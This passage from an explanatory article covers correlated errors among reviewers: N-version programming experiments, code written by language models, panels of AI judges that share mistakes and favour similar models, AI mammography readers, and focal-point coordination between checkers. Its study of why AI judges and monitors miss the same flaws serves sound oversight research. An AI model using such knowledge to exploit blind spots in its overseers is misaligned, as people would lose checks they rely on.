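- If two reviewers erred independently, both would miss 0.059² ≈ 0.0035.
- In fact both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0251, about seven times as many.

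Ines and Paul tend to miss the same flaws because the same changes are hard for both of them. Out of 10,000 flawed changes, Ines misses 590, and 500 of those are hard. So if all you know about a change is that Ines missed its flaw, it was probably hard, and Paul's chance of missing the flaw too is about 43 per cent instead of 6.

More reviewers of the same kind help much less than the multiplication suggests:

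| Reviewers | Flaws that all of them miss, per 10,000 | If their errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 590 | 590 |
| 2 | 251 | 35 |
| 3 | 125 | 2 |
| 5 | 31 | 0.007 |

After the second reviewer, nearly all the remaining flaws are hard ones, so each additional reviewer catches only half of them. The figures in the table are for a rule under which a single objection blocks the change. If a majority of three reviewers decides instead, they miss 5.0 per cent of flaws, only slightly fewer than the 5.9 per cent that one reviewer misses, because the majority still misses half of the hard ones. If each reviewer missed hard flaws with probability 0.7, a majority vote would miss 78 per cent of them, so voting would do worse than a single reviewer on the flaws where the company most needs help.

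The model gives the direction of the error but rarely its size. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that estimating θ for a single case would take many separately written programs, which nobody has outside an experiment.

### Working apart and working differently

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the two checkers come from the same pool, so the same cases are hard for both. Ines and Paul work in separate offices, but they can still miss the same errors because they took the same course and use the same scanner.

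Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to checkers who use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

E[θ<sub>A</sub>θ<sub>B</sub>] = E[θ<sub>A</sub>]E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

Cov, the covariance, is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both methods and negative when cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, the joint miss rate can be lower than it would be under independence.

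Suppose Paul stops reading the code and instead logs in as one customer to try to open another customer's records. He now easily catches the flaw in the web address, but he may miss a password left in the source code. His overall miss rate is still 0.059, but a different 10 per cent of cases are hard for him.

| Type of flaw | Share of flaws | Ines misses | Paul misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
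| Hard only for Ines | 10% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Hard only for Paul | 10% | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Easy for both | 80% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the shares, is about 0.0011. Although neither checker has become better at the job, the two together now let through 11 flaws in 10,000 instead of 251, fewer than the 35 that independent errors would produce.

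Such complete separation is unlikely. If half of Paul's hard cases were also hard for Ines, the two would together let through 131 in 10,000. Their joint rate would match the rate for independent checkers only if the overlap fell to a tenth. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. Even without that assumption, a mixed pair always does at least as well as the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair, because E[(θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>)²] cannot be negative.

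This is the theoretical case for forced diversity, which means requiring checkers to use different methods, training or tools as well as to work apart. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) adds that forced diversity is a good hedge for a manager who can't tell which method is better. Suppose method A produces a faulty program 10 per cent of the time and method B 40 per cent, and that, in the worst case, any two faulty programs fail on the same inputs. The chance that both programs are faulty is 4 per cent with one program from each method, and 6.25 per cent if two teams each pick a method by tossing a coin. If both teams picked A, the chance would be only 1 per cent, but if both picked B, it would be 16 per cent.

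Adding a reviewer who makes different errors doesn't help much, though, if he misses too many flaws. Suppose the company replaces Paul with someone who misses 60 per cent of flaws at random. His errors are independent of Ines's, but together they let through 354 flaws in 10,000, more than the 251 that two reviewers like Ines would. Littlewood and colleagues warn managers that a new method can be so much less reliable that its novelty doesn't make up for it.

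They also note that diversity can backfire when the majority decides. For example, three reviewers with different methods might check for three flaws. Ines misses flaws 1 and 2, Paul misses 2 and 3, and the third reviewer misses 1 and 3. Each flaw gets past two of the three reviewers, so the majority passes all three, although each reviewer alone would have caught one. If one objection is enough to block a change, the same team catches all three flaws.

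### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested independence on real programs. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 mostly geometrical conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students could consult any book but not each other.

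Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post, redid the calculation and found that about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson's chosen significance level required only 2.33 to reject independence. At least four programs failed together on 361 inputs, and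 eight did on two inputs.

The programs contained 45 faults, about half of which occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes, so different angles can look equal to a computer that keeps a limited number of digits. Other programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of the points is zero. They forgot that the angle is 180 degrees when that point lies between the other two.

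Programs with the same mistake did not necessarily fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that had it, but it caused two or more programs to fail together on only eight inputs. Conversely, Knight and Leveson later found that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in very different parts of the programs.

Working at different universities did not prevent programmers from making the same errors, and neither did experience. All the shared faults in the first analysis appeared at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar", as one would expect if the difficulty lies largely in the task.

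The extra programs were still useful. Popov and colleagues reanalysed the data for pairs with one program from each university, counting a pair as failing only when both programs did. A single program failed on average 702 times in a million and a pair 11 times, a 64-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed only about 0.4 times in a million, 30 times less often than it did. All the joint failures came from 36 of the 162 pairs.

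### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Avizienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles: John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They said that the experiment had tested a "casual programming process" rather than N-version programming, since it used students, a small problem, too little testing and no strict rules of isolation. They had run their own experiment with six teams, six programming languages and a 64-page specification (the document that sets out what a program must do). Of the 82 faults they removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. They argued that a rigorous process would eliminate most of the faults that Knight and Leveson had found.

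Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the Los Angeles team had never tested independence. The team had counted identical faults rather than failures on the same input, which are what matter to a voting system. Knight and Leveson also rejected the charge of poor quality, because their 27 programs failed on average on 0.07 per cent of inputs, far less often than the programs in those Los Angeles experiments that had published failure rates. They thought the long specification was a weakness, because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results and so left the teams little room to differ. They also pointed to a later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which included Kelly among its researchers and came to the same conclusion about independence.

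Joseph also objected that a vote goes wrong only if the failing programs give the same wrong answer. If they disagree, the system can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no answer when it should. That is true of a missile defence system, but it matters less for a release check, because the company can hold the release while somebody investigates the disagreement.

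Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, agreed with Knight and Leveson on the main point but gave their critics some support. In the NASA study, taking a majority vote among three programs reduced failures only about fourfold compared with single programs. But in a later experiment with stricter procedures and much heavier testing, 11 of 12 programs had no known fault by the end, and in a vote of three, two faultless programs will always outvote a bad one. Careful work makes joint failures rarer by leaving fewer faults to coincide, but it doesn't make the remaining faults independent.

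Bishop also suspected that the missile problem was close to a worst case because of the task's structure, not the programmers. Suppose a program should answer yes if any one of several conditions is met. A version that wrongly counts one condition as met still gives the right answer whenever another condition really is met, so its mistake shows only on inputs where the right answer is no, and those inputs are the same for every version. If they make up a tenth of the total, two versions with completely unrelated mistakes will fail together about ten times as often as they would by chance. The missile problem has many such steps, and Bishop estimated that they could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred. This would help explain why unrelated faults coincided, but it also makes the size of the effect in this one experiment a poor guide to other tasks.

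### Programs written by language models

N-version programming never became common, partly because writing a program five times costs about five times as much as writing it once. Language models have removed most of that cost, and in 2026 two teams tested whether programs written by models fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with the original specification. They used 69 combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs that followed. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.

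One mistake accounted for most of the faulty programs. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is huge, although a small one would cover them. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the tool helped only slightly, because the failures still matched exactly in 55 per cent of pairs from different tools, against 65 per cent of pairs from the same tool.

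Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circles seem to be a case of difficulty rather than ambiguity, since the requirement is clear and the programs got the geometry wrong. The models' training data also overlap, so they may have learned the same shortcut from the same text.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program with 10,469 failures, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. The programs written with OpenAI's Codex had no failures, so on this task someone who happened to choose Codex would have done better than a vote.

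Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a much broader test, with 12 models, 224 contest problems and five languages. Overall, voting among three programs gave 43 per cent of the benefit it would have given if the programs had failed independently. When all three came from one model, it gave 27 per cent. Using five programs instead of three hardly changed either figure.

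The comparison of kinds of variety bears directly on Littlewood and Miller's theory. Mixing models raised the share from 27 to 44 per cent. Mixing programming languages raised it from 37 to 44, and mixing prompts, including one that asked for unconventional solutions, raised it only from 41 to 44. A new prompt gives the same model another try, much like moving Ines to another office. Another model brings different training, but evidently the training doesn't differ enough to prevent shared errors.

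Even programs that seem to fail in different ways can share a cause. On one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 different patterns of failure among 34 faulty programs, and most arose because the programs used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. No pair of models beat the best single model, for which 98 per cent of the programs that passed a basic screening were fully right. The 12 models are well behind the best current models, so these rates will have changed. In the study, stronger models had less in common with other models, but repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

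### When the specification is wrong

All these programmers, human or not, started from a specification written by somebody else. If it is vague, separate teams can fill the gap with the same wrong guess. In an experiment on reactor shutdown software at Karlsruhe, which Bishop reviews, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults were left, and 10 of them were specification faults. Testing had removed most of the coding mistakes but few of the specification faults. In another reactor project, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version. All the faults that remained when the researchers compared the programs came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements, and two of them appeared in two versions.

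A specification can also be clear but wrong. Suppose that under the written requirements at Ines and Paul's company, any logged-in customer may open any record. Ines reads the code and finds that it meets the requirements. Paul logs in as one customer, opens another's record and marks the test as passed, since the requirements allow this. Although they worked separately and used different methods, both relied on the same wrong requirement, so the leak goes live.

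In the model, a wrong requirement creates cases for which θ is 1 under every method that takes the requirement as its standard. If such cases make up 1 per cent of all flaws in the earlier example, the joint miss rate of Ines and the new Paul rises from 0.0011 to 0.99 × 0.0011 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011, ten times as high. A hundred more reviewers, each using a different method based on the same requirement, could not bring it below 0.01. Bishop calls the result of relying too much on diverse software "high conformity to the wrong specification".

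Knight and Leveson's experiment could not have detected an error in its own requirements. They had taken care to remove ambiguities from the specification, and they believed that none of the shared faults came from it. But they identified failures by comparing the 27 programs with a reference program that followed the same requirements. If those requirements had called for a launch at the wrong moment, all 28 programs would have agreed and the experiment would have recorded a success.

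Some researchers have tried giving each team a different specification. Kelly and Avizienis used three, in three notations, but the same person wrote them all, so a misunderstanding of the task could have ended up in all three. Specifications written by different people, however, may not describe the same program.

Bishop suggests putting the difference at a higher level, with a second protection system that works on another principle. Aircraft designers do this when they fit instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical effects. Littlewood and colleagues caution that the two systems' errors may still not be independent, since the designers of both may find the same situations hard. For Ines and Paul's company, the equivalent would be a reviewer who never sees the requirements and works from what the company has promised its customers about their data.

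## How often do AI judges make the same mistakes, and does mixing models help?

A company that wants a reviewer with different training from Ines and Paul could use an AI model, or a panel of models from several developers. A model used this way is usually called a judge. Judges grade other models' answers, review code and label data. People often use several so that when one judge makes a mistake, the others can outvote it.

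### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on three sets of tasks. The first two used public results from multiple-choice exams, covering 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University. In the third, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

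Two good models agree most of the time because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random picking would give about 13 per cent, and the average pair matched on 42 per cent.

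Some of this agreement comes from models sharing a company or base architecture, but on Helm, accuracy mattered much more. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Coming from the same company added two percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rose by more than 13 points, to about 74 per cent. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added about seven points and a shared base architecture eight, while the same increase in accuracy added five.

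Shared errors distort grading. Kim and colleagues took the best model from each company and used its answers as the answer key for all the others. Each judge scored weaker models too high, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It scored better models too low because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

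An AI reviewer that can only approve or reject has one way to be wrong about a flawed change, so two reviewers that both miss the flaw always give the same wrong answer. The relevant measure for such reviewers is how often they err on the same cases, and the 60 per cent figure does not tell us what share of flaws both would miss.

### Correcting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that uses every question, including those that one or both models got right. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate each one is:

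similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. To calculate chance agreement, Goel and colleagues suppose that each model gives the right answer its average probability on every question and splits the rest evenly among the wrong answers.

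If two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on a multiple-choice exam with four options, they would by chance both pick the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.013. Their chance agreement is therefore 0.653. If they agree 80 per cent of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42. A score of 0 means that two models agree no more often than chance, and the maximum is 1.

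Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers, to avoid comparing a model with its offshoots. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions.

They also had nine models judge other models' free-form answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after a correction for how accurate those models were. One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, passed 71 per cent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from a larger Llama model made by Meta. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, however, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent. Barring a model from grading itself therefore doesn't remove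 the bias.

### Why better models err more alike

Neither team established why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Developers may be converging on the same training text and methods. Goel and colleagues found the trend stronger in models further trained to follow instructions. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, since models that knew the true answer would all give it and be marked wrong.

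As models improve, their errors could also become more correlated without any convergence, because improvement tends to remove the scattered errors first. Suppose a tenth of the questions in an exam are tricky. Two weak models each miss 30 per cent of the ordinary questions and 90 per cent of the tricky ones, while two strong models each miss 2 per cent and 80 per cent. On any given question, the models in each pair err independently. The correlation between the weak models' errors is 0.14, and between the strong models' errors it is 0.62, because most of the strong models' remaining mistakes are on the tricky questions. If each tricky question also has one tempting wrong option, the strong models will choose the same wrong answer when they both miss it.

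### What nine judges are worth

The correlation in that example is the phi coefficient, φ. For two judges who err with probabilities *p* and *q*, and who both err with probability *r*, it is

φ = (*r* − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The correlation between two judges' errors, φ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If Ines and Paul each miss ten flaws in a hundred, including five that they both miss, φ is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09 ≈ 0.44.

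Survey statisticians have a formula that turns such a correlation into a number of votes. The average of *n* independent votes varies by chance, and its variance is a single vote's variance divided by *n*. If *k* votes have an average correlation of φ, the variance of their average is larger than that by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)φ. They are therefore as steady as a smaller number of independent votes:

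effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Ines and Paul, with φ at 0.44, are worth about 1.4 votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" neither implies nor contradicts "A man is being paid to perform". A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer.

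On the main set of 1,000 pairs, φ averaged 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. More judges would hardly have helped, since at that correlation five are worth 1.95 votes, a hundred are worth 2.5, and the limit is 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's 2.18 barely changed when Kohli reworded the instructions or reversed the order of the labels, but it fell to 1.94 when the judges reasoned step by step before answering.

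Kohli also simulated a panel in which each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently of the others. The simulated panel was right about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for the real panel, a gap of 22 percentage points. The real panel's best judge scored 71.8 per cent alone. On two other sets of sentences the gap was 14.0 and 7.6 points, and the best single judge was more accurate than the real panel on both.

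All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Many of the errors were also of the same kind. Half the mistakes on those 51 pairs came from wrongly calling a pair a contradiction, although only 16.5 per cent of the 1,000 pairs were contradictions.

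More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent. A statistical method that estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of votes lowered it to 70.7. Across all the datasets, no reliable method recovered more than about a tenth of the shortfall. A method that used the correlations between judges recovered a fifth on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

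The panel was wrong on 280 pairs. On 51 of them, every judge was wrong, so no weighting of their votes could have produced the right label. On the other 229, at least one judge chose the right label, but the weighting methods mostly failed to identify which judges were right.

### Similar models or hard questions?

The nine judges may share blind spots because of how their developers built them, or some sentence pairs may be hard for any judge. We can't tell which from the correlation alone. In the last section's example of easy and hard flaws, uneven difficulty by itself gives Ines and Paul a φ of 0.39, almost exactly Kohli's figure.

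To separate the two explanations, one has to measure difficulty, and researchers have done this in two ways that give very different answers.

Kohli measured the difficulty of each sentence pair by how much the people who had labelled it disagreed. Difficulty explained only 6.8 per cent of the 22-point shortfall when the pairs were sorted into three bands, and 13.5 per cent when they were sorted into ten. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

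The others inferred difficulty from the models' own mistakes, with a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its usual form, the chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

P(correct) = σ(*a<sub>i</sub>*θ<sub>*j*</sub> + *d<sub>i</sub>*)

Here θ is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The researcher finds the values that best fit the results, then looks for any correlation the fit doesn't explain.

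*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) used a model of this kind to study teams playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players rely on one another's hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for what a hint meant. Five language models read transcripts of the opening rounds and tried to work out which convention each player was using. Three observers judged each player, so a joint failure meant all three were wrong.

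Three copies of the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, were all wrong about 19 times as often as independent observers of the same accuracy would be. Difficulty and accuracy alone predicted a ratio of about 11, and the remaining factor of 1.66 was specific to the model. That factor was smaller for less accurate models and vanished for the two weakest. Beaumaster and Schrater conclude that most of the association comes from shared difficulty, and that the model-specific part grows as models improve.

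*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) compared 395 models on almost 28,000 questions and found a median similarity of 0.498 on Goel and colleagues' measure. After an adjustment for difficulty, the median correlation between models' remaining errors was −0.018, which is practically zero. The two numbers are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the adjustment. A separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, however, found a small positive link between models from different families.

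Inferring difficulty from the models' own errors can hide shared blind spots. If every model has the same blind spot, they all miss the same questions, and the method rates those questions as hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) demonstrated this with 57 simple programs that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of them were random forests, which all combine many decision trees. The forests' errors looked unrelated when analysed alone, but adding other kinds of program, which correctly predicted some of the cases the forests missed, made the shared errors visible. Similarly, OpenAI's models on the Helm leaderboard looked independent of one another until the comparison included models from other companies.

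The fitting method is another reason to treat Zinner's average correlation of −0.018 as weak evidence that the models err independently. When the fit gives each question its own difficulty, the unexplained errors on that question have to roughly cancel out across the models, so if some did worse than predicted, others must have done better. The remaining correlation, averaged over all pairs of *m* models, is then close to −1/(*m* − 1). With hundreds of models, that is just below zero, whatever blind spots they share.

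The Hanabi result has a milder version of this problem. About a quarter of the players had received no hint, so the transcript contained no evidence about them. Most of the models' answers for these players were "A", the convention listed first in the instructions. A player with no hint who really used convention B would then look hard to read, when the models had in fact all fallen back on the same default. (They did so without being asked to match, unlike models that match on purpose.)

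Kohli's measure avoids this circularity but probably errs in the opposite direction. A sentence pair can be easy for people and hard for every language model, and Kohli's method counts the resulting errors as unexplained. The method also treats the label most people chose as correct, though on a contested pair that label may be little more than a popular opinion.

| Study | Where the measure of difficulty comes from | What remains after the adjustment |
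|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Disagreement among 100 people | 86 to 93 per cent of the shortfall on the main dataset |
| Beaumaster and Schrater | The errors of the five models | Nothing for the two weakest models; for the strongest, 1.66 times the predicted joint errors |
| Zinner | The errors of the 395 models | Almost no correlation on average; a small one in the ten-model test |
| Jo and colleagues | The errors of the models on each leaderboard | Much less than before, sometimes slightly negative, depending on which models are included |

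Jo and colleagues give the most reason for caution, partly because Nikhil Garg worked on both their paper and Kim and colleagues'. They reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards and found that accounting for difficulty shrank the correlations sharply and turned some negative. They think the models on Hugging Face do share errors beyond difficulty, because the models fell into clusters that matched who had built them. They could not tell whether the same is true of the models on Helm. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors, so researchers have to decide beforehand what should count as difficulty.

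Goel and colleagues dismissed question difficulty as an explanation for their trend because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. That doesn't settle how much of the similarity arises because some questions are harder than others. Zinner's analysis deserves the least weight of the group. It comes from a small outlet, only about 4 per cent of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare, and the published files contain summaries instead of the models' individual answers.

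Human disagreement misses too much of what makes a question hard for models, while using the models' own errors to measure difficulty counts too much. Difficulty probably explains more of the judges' shared mistakes than the 7 to 14 per cent that Kohli found, but less than the nearly complete share that Zinner reports. That range is wide, and the studies also used different tasks.

### What mixing models can fix

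A company choosing reviewers doesn't need an exact figure for difficulty, but it does need to know whether another model would catch what the first one misses. That depends on who finds the missed cases hard:

- *Only one model misses them.* A model from another developer should help. In the Hanabi study, the model-specific layer of joint errors disappeared when the three observers were different models.
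- *All current language models miss them, but people don't.* Adding another language model does little, whatever its brand. A person, or a tool that works in a different way, can help. This is the situation if Kohli's reading is right.
- *The evidence is missing or misleading for everyone.* No mix of reviewers solves this. The company has to gather more evidence, for instance by running the software, or hold the release.

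Beaumaster and Schrater found that three copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong on 9.0 per cent of players who had received a hint. Teams of three different Claude models were all wrong on 7.5 per cent, although their members were less accurate on average. If the mixed teams' members had been just as accurate but made their errors independently, the figure would have been about 0.5 per cent. Mixing models from a single developer provides limited diversity, but replacing one of the four Claude models with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini left the figure at 7.5 per cent.

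A model's developer is a poor guide to which models to combine. The three most correlated pairs on Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a φ of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's worth fell from 2.18 votes to 1.93. Zinner also found almost no relation between which models failed together and who had developed them. Kim and colleagues did find that sharing a developer raises the correlation, but a buyer would learn more by testing candidate models on the same known flaws and counting the flaws that both models in a pair miss.

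How the company uses the verdicts also matters. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member because the majority decided. If a person instead reviewed every case on which the judges disagreed, and got them all right, Kohli's figures imply that the only remaining errors would be the 29 in 1,000 cases where all nine judges gave the same wrong label. The best judge working alone made 282. The person would have to review 681 of the 1,000 cases.

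### Mammograms read by people and machines

People and machines learn to read images in very different ways, so we might expect a person and a machine to miss different things. The largest body of evidence on this comes from breast screening, where many European programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram.

In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard double reading or screening with AI support (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.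 An earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in the review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

This is good evidence for that way of screening, but it does not isolate the effect of diversity, because the AI did more than add a different kind of judgement. It gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk images the AI also marked suspicious areas. The trial could have found more cancers because radiologists and the AI made different errors, because the AI was simply better at finding tumours, or because radiologists looked harder at images they knew to be risky. It had no group in which a radiologist and the AI read separately under the same rules as two radiologists.

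Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, its radiologists did not see the AI's results. One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, and two radiologists found 250. The radiologist and AI did at least as well, but a more sensitive reader would raise the total even if it tended to miss the same cancers as the radiologist. To show that diversity was responsible, the researchers would need to compare how often both readers missed a cancer with how often each missed one alone.

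Pairing an AI with a human can also work less well than their separate results suggest. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI and the radiologists spotted similar shares of cancers as first readers, 83.6 and 84.3 per cent. After a radiologist acting as second reader had made the final decision, the share was 90.7 per cent when a radiologist had read first but only 85.2 per cent when the AI had. The AI had raised many more false alarms, which may have made the second readers quicker to dismiss its correct alarms.

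There is some direct evidence that people and machines miss different tumours. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* looked at 26 cancers that only the AI or only the human readers had caught. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those the human readers missed. But the researchers chose only cases where the AI and the human readers disagreed, so the sample excludes every cancer that both missed.

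## How can checkers converge without an agreement or a common error?

Reviewers who make different mistakes protect a company only if they report what they find. Under tacit coordination, Ines and Paul may both doubt a change and still approve it, because each expects the other to approve it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling explained how people match each other's choices in this way.

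### Answers that stand out

In one of Schelling's games, two people who can't talk to each other each call heads or tails, and both win a prize if their calls match. In traditional game theory, the names of the options don't matter, so the players can't expect to match more than half the time. In practice most people call heads, and they match far more often. Schelling also asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if they hadn't arranged a place, and the most common answer was Grand Central Terminal. Heads and Grand Central are focal points because each player expects the other to think of them, even though heads is no better than tails and Grand Central is not an especially pleasant place to wait.

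For a reviewer, "approve" is a natural focal point. Most changes are sound and most reviews end in approval, so a reviewer who knew nothing about a change would still guess that her colleague had approved it. If she wants her verdict to match his, she can approve without opening the file, and the company then learns nothing about the code from her approval.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, set out to separate the different reasons people can have for giving the same answer. Suppose two people each have to name a positive number. One may say 7 simply because it came to mind (primary salience), or because she thinks it came to the other person's mind (secondary salience). Or she may look for a rule that would lead both of them to a single answer (Schelling salience), and say 1 because it is the smallest, even if hardly anyone thinks of 1 first.

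Mehta and her co-authors found that people match more often when they are trying to than when any valid answer will do, so they must be doing more than saying what comes to mind. A change in the most popular answer also suggests that they are following a rule and not just guessing what would first come to the other person's mind. Ballestero and colleagues saw such changes in language models. When asked for any positive number, the models said 1 only 5.8 per cent of the time, and three other numbers were more popular. When asked to match a partner, they said 1 in 78.8 per cent of cases. When they had to match on a letter, "e", the most common letter in English text, rose from fifth place to half of all answers. Ballestero and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to separate such guessing (secondary salience) from rule-following (Schelling salience).

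Primary salience alone is not tacit coordination, which begins when one checker's verdict depends on what she expects another to decide. If Ines approves changes out of habit, she would approve them even if Paul were not reviewing them too, so her habit is closer to a blind spot.

### When agreement pays

Some organisations reward checkers for agreeing, often because agreement is the only thing they can measure. Suppose Ines and Paul can each tell a flawed change from a sound one 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent on any given change. If both report what they think, they match when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they match 68 per cent of the time. If both pass every change without reading the code, they always match, so a manager who judges reviewers by how often they agree will rate them higher for doing this.

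Two reviewers can still be honest if flaws are common and each expects the other to be honest. If half of all changes are flawed, a reviewer who sees a flaw can expect an honest colleague to report one 68 per cent of the time, so her best choice is to report it too.

Flaws are usually much rarer. Suppose only one change in ten has one. When Ines thinks she has found a flaw, the chance that she is right is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31 per cent, because false alarms on the many sound changes outnumber real discoveries. The chance that Paul will also report a flaw is then only 38 per cent. Saying "pass" would match his answer 62 per cent of the time, so she passes a change she suspects, even though she expects Paul to be honest. Once Paul works this out, he has even less reason to report a flaw.

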